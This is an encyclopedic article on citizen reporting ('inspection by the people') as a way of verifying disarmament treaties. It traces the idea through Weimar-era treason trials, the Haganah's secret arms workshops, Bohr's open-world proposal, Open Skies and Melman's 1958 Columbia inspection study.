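# Inspection by the people: citizen reporting and societal verification in disarmament

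## What inspection by the people means and what it was meant to add

Inspection by the people is a proposed method for checking whether governments keep their disarmament treaties. Ordinary citizens would report their own government's violations to an international body, and the treaty would protect those who did. Seymour Melman of Columbia University named the idea in 1958, and Lewis Bohn independently devised much the same scheme. Planners took it seriously around 1960, when the United Nations had "general and complete disarmament" on its agenda, meaning the abolition of all national armed forces except those needed for internal order. Interest then faded until after the Cold War, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in *Societal Verification* (1993). Analysts of satellite images and social media have since borrowed the term "societal verification". No major arms treaty appears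 to require citizens to report violations. Supporters proposed such a clause for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a workshop at Princeton University.

In the simplest form of the proposal, a treaty bans a type of missile, and a machinist at an engineering works notices that the parts she is making have to meet dimensions and withstand temperatures that make sense only for that missile. Telling a foreigner would ordinarily be a crime. In *Arms Control Procedure*, Barry Portnoy (1971) noted that both the United States and the Soviet Union punished the disclosure of national security information severely. Under the proposal, however, the treaty obliges her government to pass a law requiring her to report what she has noticed. She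 writes to the international inspectorate, which receives reports and checks compliance, and her government may not punish her for it. The inspectorate then has to find out whether she is right.

### How states check a treaty without asking anyone

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the work into four steps: collecting data, putting it into usable form, analysing it, and deciding whether what was observed is a violation. The machinist's letter contributes only to the first step, and assessing such a letter is much harder than writing one.

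States have mostly collected their evidence through national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other remote sensors, which it can use without entering the other country. The SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited US and Soviet missile launchers and missile defences, relied on these sensors alone (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). On-site inspection sends foreign or international inspectors to places inside a state, so it needs that state's consent.

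It has been hard to get states to consent to on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. Their 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and relied on remote sensors to check compliance. The two countries did not accept an elaborate system of inspections until their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors mostly visit sites that the host country has declared, though some treaties also allow challenge inspections at places where a state might be hiding something.

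Bohn called his version of citizen reporting non-physical inspection, because it looks for violations in what people know rather than in places and objects, and so needs no sensors or site visits. Telling foreign inspectors about a secret weapon looks much like spying, and satellite observation once raised a similar problem. SIPRI distinguishes verification from espionage by what international law accepts. Arms treaties made satellite observation lawful verification through express clauses that forbid a party to interfere with the other side's technical means or to defeat them by deliberate concealment. A reporting clause would give citizens' reports roughly the same status. In Rotblat's version, disclosure to the international body would no longer be treason and would become part of the country's own law.

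The comparison is limited because the machinist is one of the government's own citizens. Leaving the machinist alone means giving up some authority over a citizen, which leaving a foreign satellite alone does not.

### Fewer weapons or none

Arms control limits weapons, or what states do with them, but leaves the parties armed, while disarmament gets rid of the weapons. This difference determines how much inspectors can safely miss.

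The treaties between Washington and Moscow aimed at a stable balance. They counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. The usual standard for verification is what Mayhew and colleagues call "sufficient confidence", a political judgement that the evidence is good enough, rather than certainty. That standard becomes stricter as the numbers fall. Missing ten per cent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than missing ten per cent of 100, and once everyone else has none, one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences. Remote sensors also help less as treaties turn from missiles to warheads, which are far smaller.

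Rotblat estimated that the technical methods of the early 1990s could verify cuts down to a few per cent of the arsenals of the time. He wrote that states generally accept methods that are 90 to 95 per cent effective for other kinds of weapon, but that the complete elimination of nuclear weapons required an error very close to zero. He wanted citizens to close that gap. Most of the early proposals were likewise part of plans for general and complete disarmament. Portnoy was less ambitious and wanted to try the idea in the strategic arms talks of his day.

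### What sensors miss and workers know

Weapons development is conventionally divided into four stages: research and development, testing, production and deployment. The case for citizen reporting is largely that physical methods of verification cover some of these stages better than others.

Remote sensing is best at detecting nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, if it is above ground, puts debris into the air, and instruments can pick up both at great distances. Deployment is also hard to hide, because satellites can photograph missile sites. But Portnoy pointed out that a satellite picture of a missile does not show whether it carries one warhead or several. An inspector would have to stand within a few feet to tell, and the host might change the warheads before he arrived.

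Weapons research and development, and much weapons production, take place indoors in buildings that look like any others. Inspectors can enter a building, but Portnoy relayed the argument that no conceivable amount of on-site inspection could cover every structure capable of housing a weapons laboratory or production line, especially in a state-run economy. Past treaties stationed permanent monitors at missile factories, an approach that works for factories already known to exist.

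The people who could report are most numerous during research and production, the stages where satellites and inspectors find least. Research needs sophisticated facilities at key centres and highly skilled staff, and production needs many workers, but a small team could test or deploy weapons in a remote area with few witnesses. Research and production also come early. If a report arrives while a weapon is still in the laboratory, the other parties have longer to respond, and a government has less to gain by starting. Workers can also know things that are difficult to measure from outside, such as how good a weapon is. Portnoy expected reporting to help with limits on the quality of weapons, whereas the physical methods dealt mainly with quantities.

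He thought the largest effect might come even if no one sent a letter. After years of telling its people that the treaty served their interests and that they should report breaches, a government that wanted to cheat would have to recruit thousands of them to help. The campaign would make helpers harder to find and leave officials unsure what the real policy was. But Portnoy quotes a warning from the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool that no inspection scheme is likely to succeed against a population united in deceiving the inspectors. He wanted reporting to begin as a supplement to conventional methods, and to be relied on more only as the parties gained experience.

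### Four conditions for a reporting system

Portnoy listed four things that a reporting system must have:

- enough people who are willing to report;
- a safe channel between them and the inspectorate;
- knowledge, meaning that people learn of the violation and recognise it as one;
- an inspectorate that can tell true reports from false.

The list is useful because a scheme can satisfy three of these and still be worthless.

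He thought willingness was the hardest to secure, and he doubted that a law would do it. Someone caught between a treaty law that requires reporting and a government that plainly wants silence will probably do nothing, especially if events seem to have justified the violation. He put more faith in people's belief that the treaty was good for their country and for themselves. Only a few people need to be willing. Rotblat thought that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

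The channel for citizens' reports has to keep working even if the government wants to close it. Earlier writers had suggested walk-in offices, telephone lines and even a radio transmitter in every household. Portnoy thought all of these intruded on sovereignty more than necessary. He wanted a channel that outsiders could test constantly, so that any tampering would itself be evidence of a violation.

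How many citizens would know about a violation depends heavily on what the treaty bans. Portnoy considered a freeze that left each superpower with over 1,000 nuclear delivery systems on land and over 500 under water. Neither side could then build enough extra weapons to tip the balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. Under a total ban, a "small cabal" of scientists and politicians might build three or four suitcase-sized warheads.

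The chance that a violation is reported depends heavily on how many people know of it. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 10 per cent for ten people and above 99.9 per cent for 1,000. Assuming independence overstates these chances, since colleagues share the same fears and loyalties and may well all keep quiet.

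Citizen reporting is most needed after nuclear weapons have been eliminated, when even a few warheads matter, but hiding so few may involve only a few people who could report it. Rotblat held instead that hiding a nuclear arsenal, or preparing to make a new one, takes many people with specialised skills as well as complex facilities. His argument seems right for a state that has to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but weaker for one that keeps back a handful of finished warheads from an old stockpile. Shea, writing on how to verify the 2017 prohibition treaty, says that one of the most difficult challenges is getting access to secret places where undeclared warheads may be hidden.

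People could also help make a weapon without knowing what it was. One advocate had observed that even the relatively simple V-2 rocket, the German missile of the Second World War, contained over 80,000 parts, and that no government could keep every potential reporter out of the manufacture. Portnoy asked in reply how many of those people would know what they were making. Perhaps few would in a society that released information only to those with a "need to know". The proposed remedy was for the inspectorate to educate people by advertising the telltale signs in technical journals, such as particular processes, machines and dimensions.

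Earlier advocates had noticed the problem of telling true reports from false ones but, according to Portnoy, had not tried to solve it. Honest people make mistakes, and a government planning to cheat could submit hundreds of false reports to hide a true one. So many false reports would make the inspectorate less attentive, and repeated ambiguous ones could cause one international crisis after another until the treaty collapsed. For a sense of scale, Portnoy looked at the European Commission on Human Rights, which took complaints from individuals against their governments. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and had declared about 95 per cent of them inadmissible without asking the government concerned to comment. Only about 18 cases went on to a higher body.

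The conditions can also conflict. Anonymity makes reporting safer but makes the reports harder to check. Bohn wanted telephone offices that could take anonymous calls, whereas Rotblat would have disregarded every anonymous report.

### Three activities under one name

Rotblat defined societal verification broadly, as monitoring of a treaty by the whole community, or large groups within it, using any means other than technology. Writers now use the term for at least three activities.

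Citizen reporting is the original form of inspection by the people, in which a person tells an international body about a violation in his or her own country. That person may be an insider, such as a machinist who knows of a secret programme because she works in it or supplies it, or an outsider, such as a neighbour who notices odd lorries at night. Rotblat discussed reporting by insiders separately, as whistle-blowing, and wanted organisations of scientists to keep watch on their own professions.

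In civil-society monitoring, non-governmental organisations report publicly and systematically on treaty compliance. A related early effort was the Nuclear Weapons Databook series, which the Natural Resources Defense Council in Washington began in 1984 to assemble independent information on American, Soviet and other arsenals. Such an organisation has staff and a reputation to protect, so it can do some of the screening of evidence that a lone citizen leaves to the inspectorate. Its analysts usually study what other people keep secret, and no treaty requires them to do this work.

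The newest sense covers crowdsourcing and open-source analysis. In *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, Gastelum defines the whole subject as using data the public produces to help confirm a state's compliance. She divides it into mobilization, roughly asking people to gather data, and observation, roughly studying what they have already put online. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* likewise treats social media analytics, big data and commercial satellite imagery as supplements to what governments do. Someone whose holiday photograph is used in such an analysis has not reported anything and may never learn that it was used. Bansak (2012) kept the older idea distinct by listing formal citizen reporting and whistle-blowing separately from phone sensors and computer analysis of social media.

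Treating the three as one hides a difference in what each can detect. A commercial satellite image, like a government's, shows only the roof of a laboratory, so outside analysts are best at detecting large construction, testing and deployment, which the physical methods could already detect fairly well. Outsiders may also notice some signs of research. Rotblat listed scientists who change jobs or stop publishing, the recruitment of more young engineers than a project's declared purpose would need, and bulk orders of particular equipment. These signs give reason to suspect a programme, but the people inside it can say what it is for.

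## Secret rearmament and proposals for an open world, 1919 to 1960

Some Germans reported their government's treaty violations in the 1920s, a generation before anyone proposed making such reporting a duty. Most of them were journalists who reported the violations in print, and prosecutors treated this as treason. Their reports had little effect. Melman's group at Columbia studied this case in 1958 to learn how people hide weapons production from inspectors. It also studied the underground arms industry of the Jewish community in Palestine under British rule, which almost nobody revealed.

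### How Germany hid its weapons

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany to an army of 100,000 professional soldiers and a navy of 15,000. According to German History in Documents and Images, it prohibited an air force, tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and poison gas. It also banned paramilitary organisations. The victorious powers sent the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control to see that Germany complied. Its officers complained of obstruction. According to a Reuter dispatch in the Auckland Star, *Arms in Germany* (1925), they accused the Germans of concealing the military training of young people and secretly keeping surplus weapons.

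The German armed forces, called the Reichswehr from 1921, hid both arms production and weapons. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, describes underground factories and others that worked openly but made arms as only part of their output. The armed forces hid weapons in hollow walls and in what he calls a "floating inventory" of packed consignments that travelled continually from one freight station to the next.

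Other secret rearmament work took place abroad. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published an article by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, about an agreement between the Junkers aircraft company and the Soviet government to build military aircraft factories. The disclosure set off a political crisis in Berlin, according to a history by Frank McDonough excerpted in Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024).

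According to Melman, Emil Gumbel, who wrote the study's paper on Germany, judged that extensive illegal production requires the complicity of at least part of a government. In January 1923 the defence minister and the Prussian interior minister, a Social Democrat, secretly agreed to coordinate army units with the Prussian authorities on the eastern border. Bergien's *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (2008) finds wide support for the illegal preparations among national and local officials. *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (RealClearHistory, 2018) cites resentment of limits that applied only to Germany and the poverty that followed the great inflation as reasons for ordinary people to go along.

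### Treason by newspaper

German law had no specific offence of reporting a treaty violation. Prosecutors used a 1914 espionage law and an imperial-era treason clause, which punished anyone who published news that had to be kept secret from other governments for "the good of the Reich". *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) follows four trials of pacifist journalists under these laws. The courts based their interpretation of "the good of the Reich" largely on the foreign policy of the day, so its meaning changed from one trial to the next.

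In 1922 a special court in Munich sentenced Felix Fechenbach to five years for passing information about paramilitary organisations to foreign news agencies. Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor of the Reich, took a milder view that year. He thought that revealing a forbidden arms depot was not in itself a crime, since the government was trying to comply and could tell the Allies so. It became a crime only if the report implied that the German authorities favoured or tolerated the violation.

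French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, after Germany fell behind with reparations, and even Ebermayer's limited tolerance disappeared. That August the supreme court, the Reichsgericht, sentenced the journalist Walter Oehme to a year in prison for reporting army recruitment and a secret meeting about a border defence force. The judges held that the Versailles treaty bound states and not their citizens. For a citizen, they wrote, "the good of his own state is his highest commandment". The truth of Oehme's reports could affect his sentence but not his guilt.

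German judges treated international law and criminal law as separate systems, so the government's promise to foreign powers did not protect the defendant. Later planners therefore wanted each country to write the duty to report into its own criminal law.

The third trial followed an accident on 31 March 1925, when a pontoon ferry sank during an exercise on the river Weser and eighty soldiers drowned. Berthold Jacob wrote in the pacifist newspaper *Das Andere Deutschland* that many of the dead were temporary volunteers, whom the army was training on top of its permitted 100,000 men. In 1928 the court sentenced him and his editor, Friedrich Küster, to nine months' detention in a fortress, a mild form of imprisonment, but an amnesty spared them from serving it.

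The judges criticized the two men for not going to the authorities first. Their lawyers answered that the Defence Ministry never responded to such reports. Wilhelm Groener, the minister by then, privately confirmed that in the mid-1920s the ministry and the troops had worked against each other, so nobody could tell where to take a complaint.

The best-known case is that of Carl von Ossietzky. In March 1929 his weekly, *Die Weltbühne*, published an article in which Walter Kreiser accused the Reichswehr of building an illegal air force and working with the Red Army. In November 1931 the Reichsgericht sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison for treason and the betrayal of military secrets. Kreiser fled to France, but Ossietzky stayed. He entered Tegel prison in May 1932, after President Hindenburg refused clemency, and was released in December under another amnesty. The Nazi government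 arrested him again in February 1933 and sent him to concentration camps. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, still in custody.

His daughter later asked the German courts to reopen the case. A Berlin court refused in 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the refusal in December 1992, so the conviction still stands. The Federal Court held that her new expert opinions were not new facts or evidence of the kind the law requires for a retrial.

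### What the trials did and did not deter

Tscheu argues that historians have made too much of these cases. The Reichsgericht convicted journalists of this kind of treason only eleven times, and most of those convicted had communist ties. The average sentence was eighteen months in a fortress, and prisoners could go on publishing. Jacob had said before his trial that he and his friends were "unconcerned" about prosecution. The Foreign Office repeatedly got proceedings dropped or delayed because it feared a trial would do more to convince foreigners of German cheating than the article had.

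Her figures cover journalists, who had lawyers, readers and allies in parliament. A soldier or fitter who gave away an arms cache risked murder, not just imprisonment. Members of the Black Reichswehr, illegal units attached to the army, killed people they took for traitors. Melman adds that the public generally saw any help to the Allied inspectors as betrayal.

Officials also complained that the pacifists got their facts wrong. Tscheu largely agrees and describes Jacob's articles as hearsay. The complaint should be discounted somewhat, because the court asked the Defence Ministry itself whether reports of its violations were true. In Oehme's case the judges declared all his reports untrue, at a time when the two ministries had agreed to keep their cooperation with Prussia on border defence confidential. One reason for sending reports to an international inspectorate is that a government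 is a poor judge of accusations against itself.

Gumbel's experience shows how much pressure a whistle-blower could face from people who were not nationalists. He was a statistician, a socialist and a Jew, and he had volunteered for the war before becoming a pacifist. He was already known for documenting how German courts protected right-wing killers. In *Verschwörer* ("Conspirators", 1924), he accused the republican government of letting paramilitary groups train with army weapons and facilities. He wrote that university students were an essential part of this underground army.

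*Prelude to Gleichschaltung* (Gatens, 2001) shows that Gumbel offended even his republican colleagues at Heidelberg, a university with a liberal reputation. They objected to his politics, his sarcasm and his uncollegial manners. The first disciplinary hearing followed an anti-war meeting in July 1924, where he spoke of the dead as men who "I won't say, fell on a field of dishonour". According to *Emil Julius Gumbel*, Albert Einstein wrote in his support in 1930. The university still dismissed him in 1932, after eight years of controversy. He left for France and then the United States, and was teaching at Columbia when Melman's study appeared.

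The German reports also had less effect on the Allies than their writers hoped. According to Tscheu, by the mid-1920s the Foreign Office hardly worried about Allied governments reading of illegal arms, because those governments already knew of most of the arms and to some extent tolerated them. It worried instead that voters in France, Belgium and Britain might push their governments to act. The timing of Voigt's article supports this account, since the Allies agreed to withdraw the control commission nine days after the article appeared. The commission left at the end of January 1927. Better reporting channels would have changed little, because the governments entitled to enforce the treaty no longer wanted to.

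### Palestine: a secret that thousands kept

Britain governed Palestine under an international mandate until 1948 and banned private armies. The Haganah, the underground army of the Jewish community, ran an arms industry there for about twenty years despite the ban. Melman, who interviewed some of the people who had run it, reports a network of workshops that each employed between a handful and more than a hundred people. The workshops made small arms, automatic weapons, grenades, and three-inch mortars and their shells. The network had its own stores, transport, finance and modest research, and its headquarters looked like ordinary business offices.

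The British were capable inspectors. They searched roads, ports and airports, and went from house to house under curfew. Yet according to Melman they found no more than one per cent of the arms that the Haganah made or smuggled in.

The workers hid production behind things that inspectors expected or disliked. One workshop was in a leather tannery that smelled so bad British officers would not go in. The staff of an underground ammunition factory said its imported copper was for lipstick tubes, and they test-fired cartridges only when a passing train covered the noise, as the firearms writer Vining describes. The public did not learn of the factory until 1987, when a schoolteacher read a former worker's diary.

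These tricks alone do not explain the result, because any of the workers could have given them away. The community regarded the Jewish Agency as its real government and the Haganah as its army, and former leaders told Melman that they knew of no proven British agent inside the organisation. Citizen reporting would be least useful in a situation like this. A reward, a safe address or a legal duty to report would have meant little to people who thought the inspectors were the enemy.

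The one per cent figure is somewhat uncertain because Melman's account relies heavily on the men who had evaded the search, and they had little reason to play down their success. Police sometimes found a great deal. JTA's *Arms Cache Discovered in Tel Aviv Believed to Contain 750,000 in Weapons* reports that they uncovered one of the largest Haganah dumps in an engineering plant. The inspectors were also foreign rulers whom much of the population wanted to leave. Inspectors invited by the country's own government under a treaty might get more help.

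Germany was much more divided. Melman notes that part of the population was hostile to rearmament, yet the programme continued even though some citizens were willing to expose it. A violation can therefore succeed when the whole public keeps silent, but it can also succeed with a divided public if the government controls the courts and its treaty partners would rather not know.

### Bohr's argument for an open world

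Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had founded the quantum theory of the atom, wanted a world with much less secrecy, so that nobody would need to inform on anyone. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British and American bomb project. He set out his case in memoranda to President Roosevelt in July 1944 and March 1945.

He first argued that the discoveries behind the bomb came from international science, so other industrial countries would be able to repeat the work and any American and British lead would be temporary. Once several states had the bomb, all of them would live with the possibility of sudden destruction. He thought a short-lived advantage was not worth "a perpetual menace to human security", and concluded that avoiding an arms race required international control of the new materials.

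But no state could rely on that control unless it knew about the others' industrial activity and military preparations, which governments guard closely. Bohr accepted that no government would normally be so open. He thought this case might be different because governments had no defence against the weapon, and each would gain protection it could not obtain alone.

Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, when an offer might still look like confidence and not a threat. He thought scientists who had known one another before the war could make the first contacts. Churchill disliked the idea, and in September 1944 he and Roosevelt agreed to do the opposite. They called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

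Bohr published his open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, sixteen days before the Korean War began. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and negotiations on atomic control had failed. In 1944 he had presented openness mainly as a requirement for control, but now he asked for openness first. If people and information could cross borders freely, he argued, each country would know about conditions, technical projects and military preparations in the others, and could judge the other countries on evidence instead of suspicion. Agreements that were impossible between closed states would then become possible. His goal was "an open world", in which a nation gained standing through what it contributed to the common culture.

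The argument for openness seems to require the trust it is meant to produce. A government that fears attack will regard its secrets as part of its defence and want some security before it gives them up. Bohr answered that all sides would open up together and that the danger was great enough to make them do it. But the exchange was unequal, because a closed state had far more to reveal than an open one and might also have to loosen its hold on its own people.

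An open society can also keep large secrets. The United States had a free press but still hid the Manhattan Project, and Melman notes that it did so partly by not telling workers what their work was for. The Weimar case also shows that knowing about a violation does not compel anyone to respond. Openness would still have removed much of the personal risk of reporting, because a machinist who could freely discuss her work with foreign colleagues would not have to become an informer for them to learn about it.

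### Acheson and Lilienthal: own the dangerous plants

American officials looked for a scheme that required less of political systems. In March 1946 the State Department published a report on atomic control, usually named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who headed the two groups behind it. Freeman and Yaker (1958), in *Disarmament and Atomic Control*, summarise its reasoning that a bare ban on the bomb would put too much pressure on national good faith, while a ban that depended on continuous international inspection would be impractical and cause offence.

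The report therefore divided atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. Governments could run the safe ones, which used material treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and manage everything dangerous, including the relevant research. It would license fissionable material for peaceful uses and spread its plants and stores around the world so that no country could gain much by seizing those on its territory.

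Ownership by the Authority would make inspection simpler. Under ordinary inspection, a foreign official in a national reactor must judge whether its operators intend to make a bomb. If only the Authority may run such a plant, any national plant is a violation, whatever its operators intend. Inspectors would still have to find hidden plants, and the scheme gave no special role to citizens who knew where those plants were.

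Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 that included punishments for violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, limit inspection, and keep its veto over action against violators. It later made some concessions, and in 1952 its delegate accepted permanent inspection on the condition that it did not interfere in states' domestic affairs. By then both countries had stockpiles, and Freeman and Yaker concluded a few years later that the arms race and mutual distrust had made international ownership obsolete. Attention moved from the bomb to the aircraft and missiles that carried it.

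### Open Skies and the charge of espionage

President Eisenhower's proposal at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955 reflected that change. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The main purpose was to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. Each side could use the photographs to check bases, airfields and large factories against the plans, and to spot forces gathering.

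Aerial photographs would not show what was happening indoors, and the offer gave nobody the right to speak to the people who worked there. According to Melman's study, aerial inspection would be useful for spotting men and vehicles massed for an invasion, but not for finding missiles already mounted in well-concealed positions. A country could accept the flights and remain a police state, so Eisenhower was asking for much less than Bohr had.

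Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower at Geneva that the plan was espionage. The objection had some substance, because the photographs would have given American bombers better targets without removing any weapons. The Soviet Union also had more to lose because it published so little. The American scientist Jerome Wiesner later unintentionally supported the Soviet side in his introduction to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He wrote that technical journals, newspaper leaks and the *Congressional Record* already provided a flow of American military information that was impossible to stop. The Soviet Union could therefore read in print much of the kind of information that the United States would have needed photographs to obtain.

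Negotiators continued to discuss the idea for a time. Freeman and Yaker report that the Soviet Union accepted flights over test areas "in principle", but that the two sides disagreed about where the areas should be. Meanwhile, American U-2 aircraft began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. By August 1960, American satellites were returning photographs. The United States thus obtained much of what Eisenhower had asked for without Soviet consent.

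### Teller's principle of openness

Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, contributed an essay on the feasibility of arms control and "the principle of openness" to the same issue of Daedalus. He was also the best-known scientific opponent of a nuclear test ban. He held that a determined state could conceal underground explosions, so a ban would restrain open countries, where secrets were likely to come out, but leave closed countries free to cheat. If secrecy makes agreements unsafe, it makes sense to reduce secrecy before limiting weapons.

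Violations of a rule of openness are easier to see than violations of a ban on weapons. An inspector may never find a hidden bomb, but he knows at once when someone refuses him entry or forbids an engineer to speak to him. This advantage shrinks if the state can present him with an innocent-looking building and a well-rehearsed engineer, as the Haganah's workshops did with far fewer resources than a state has.

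The order of the steps is more questionable. Requiring openness first would delay every limit on weapons until the Soviet Union stopped being a closed society, which suited Teller, who wanted testing to continue. Bohr also put openness first, but he hoped it would lead quickly to agreements. Wiesner thought governments already understood enough to start, and that they should try out well-studied measures without demanding a complete plan in advance.

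### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It came into force on 1 January 2002 and eventually had 34 parties. Each party had to accept a yearly quota of unarmed observation flights over its entire territory at short notice. The aircraft carried only agreed sensors, with cameras that could distinguish objects about 30 centimetres across, and any party could obtain copies of the images. States without reconnaissance satellites gained the most, because they could examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on what Washington or Moscow chose to show them.

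The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020. It accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, among other violations. Russia denied cheating, made complaints of its own, and left on 18 December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other parties, but they can no longer use it to fly over Russia or the United States.

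## The Columbia University study of 1958

Bohr, Eisenhower and Teller had argued about how open countries should be. Seymour Melman asked the narrower question of whether, if governments agreed to disarm, inspectors could catch one that secretly kept building missiles. He was a professor of industrial engineering, according to Columbia University Library's *Seymour Melman papers*, and he approached cheating largely as a problem of production. Somebody had to make the parts, pay for them and assemble them, and any of that work might reveal the programme.

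Melman began the study in January 1957. The resulting book, which he edited, contains his general report and eighteen papers by specialists, most on a single technique or component, such as aerial photography, government budgets or gyroscopes. He assumed a treaty that banned the production of all major military equipment, because a ban that broad would reveal the weaknesses of inspection most clearly. He called a system workable if it made cheating extremely difficult, and he accepted that no system could guarantee perfect compliance.

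The specialists took the United States as their model area. It had a large population and complicated industries, and Melman thought Americans should know what inspection would mean at home before proposing it to everyone else. The choice also made the work easier, because American census figures and trade directories described industry in more detail than anything published in the Soviet Union.

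The contributors used only public information. The paper on gyroscopes, for example, used the accuracy that a long-range missile needs to infer how precisely its gyroscopes must be made. Melman thought this restriction had probably made the findings too cautious, since secret information would reveal more points for inspectors to watch. He conceded that it might also reveal ways around the points the contributors had chosen, so it is hard to know whether the findings were too cautious or too optimistic.

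### What inspectors could check and what they would miss

The most hopeful papers dealt with testing. Jay Orear concluded that monitoring stations within 300 miles of a blast would detect any bomb appreciably larger than the "blockbusters" of the Second World War, though Teller and others disputed this for underground tests. D. G. Brennan thought a network of radar stations could make secret launches of long-range missiles virtually impossible. Melman proposed starting with these two kinds of monitoring because they did not require inspectors to enter factories.

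Factories were harder to inspect. Eugene Avallone found that a long-range missile needed gyroscope parts accurate to millionths of an inch. The machines that made them had to stand on mounts that shielded them from vibration, and few plants had such machines, so inspectors could watch those plants. But a cheating government could get other parts almost anywhere. John Walsh reported that a well-stocked radio shop sold the components of a missile's electronic guidance system. Many fuels came from common industrial chemicals, and many firms could make parts for solid-fuel rockets.

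A government might also avoid missiles altogether. In his paper on biological weapons, Vincent Groupé left open the possibility that even a small country could develop some. He warned that tests on samples could clear a guilty laboratory, because a virulent strain might grow only on a special culture medium unknown to the inspectors.

Jesse Burkhead estimated that officials could readily conceal up to $100 million in the American federal budget by moving funds between accounts or spreading them under unrelated titles. A force of 200 to 400 long-range missiles would cost $400 million to $800 million to build, and Melman judged that a government could hide this spending too by spreading it over two years. A League of Nations committee had been more optimistic in 1933, when it proposed standard accounts for military spending and tested them on the budgets of several countries.

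The worst gap concerned existing weapons. Each government would declare its stocks on the first day of inspection, and the inspectors would have to find out whether it had left any out. Military records and serial numbers might help, but a government could forge them. Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein tried another approach at a factory in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They measured how the factory's output related to inputs such as electricity and water, then used old records of those inputs to estimate its past output. The error could easily be larger than a disarmament treaty could tolerate. Rising worker productivity distorted the estimates, and the method would not reveal a factory that had always diverted a steady share of its output. Melman concluded that the problem "remains substantially unsolved".

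Melman's figures for inspection in the United States add up to between about 15,500 and 31,000 field staff, not counting administrators or the inspectors who would visit a sample of laboratories and metalworking plants.

### Three teams plan to cheat

Melman also set up three "evasion teams" and asked each to plan a way past the inspectors. The teams had the same instructions but worked separately, and each had a different mix of occupations. No soldiers or government officials took part. Team A wrote about secret production, Team B about preparations made before inspection began, and Team C about evasion by a second-rank power.

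The teams found that making complicated weapons in secret would be very difficult, even with ingenious methods. Team B thought a government would do better to hide weapons while disarmament was still being phased in, so that it could have a complete secret force in place before the inspectors were fully at work. The team suggested missiles at fixed underwater positions, and thought that as few as six men could operate some of the possible weapons. Melman agreed that hiding weapons early was most likely to succeed.

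He replied that six men could fire a weapon but could not fight a campaign without the support of at least part of the population. His own premise weakens this reply. He had chosen 200 to 400 missiles as the danger level because that many could destroy a large country's main cities and industries, and a government that wanted only to threaten or carry out such an attack would not need a campaign afterwards. More modestly, he suggested that early treaties might stop new production but let states keep and register the weapons they already had, which would give them less reason to hide any.

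The exercise took place entirely on paper, and no inspectors tried to uncover the plans. Melman thought military professionals working full time had probably devised better ones.

### How many people would it take?

Every kind of secret production needs workers, and Melman thought they could make up for what inspectors missed. He began with the price of an intercontinental missile in quantity production, which was about $2 million, and assumed that an hour of labour cost about $5 with overheads:

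- $2,000,000 ÷ $5 = 400,000 man-hours per missile
- 400,000 man-hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 200 man-years per missile
- 200 man-years × 200 to 400 missiles = 40,000 to 80,000 man-years

He thought a government frightened enough to cheat would want the missiles in about two years, which would require 20,000 to 40,000 people working at any one time. The estimate excludes research, new factories and warheads. It would be half as large for intermediate-range missiles, which cost about $1 million each.

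Melman inferred that "defection by even one man" would reveal the effort and something of its character. This claim depends on how many of the workers would know what they were doing, but the arithmetic does not measure that. It converts the whole price of the missile into labour, including the labour that went into its raw materials and electricity. The total therefore includes a miner who dug the ore, although he would not know that he was helping to build a missile.

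Workers closer to the missile might not know either. A large missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts in 6,000 to 10,000 subassemblies, so many firms could share the work. The number of people involved would then exceed the number of man-years, since many would work on the missile only briefly, but each would see less of it. Melman himself wrote that Americans in many industries commonly made parts without knowing their final use, and that this practice suited secret production very well. If one worker in a hundred understood the purpose, the 20,000 to 40,000 would include only 200 to 400 possible informers.

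A government could also choose those few hundred for their loyalty. Melman noted that the armed forces of large countries by then had many of the technical skills found in civilian life, and that a government might use servicemen, who were under military discipline, to run a secret production system.

The figures do not apply to Team B's plan. If a government hides missiles that it built legally before the treaty, the thousands of people who made them have no violation to report. Only those who moved, concealed or guarded the missiles know of the violation. Melman expected that hiding the missiles would still take many people, but he gave no estimate.

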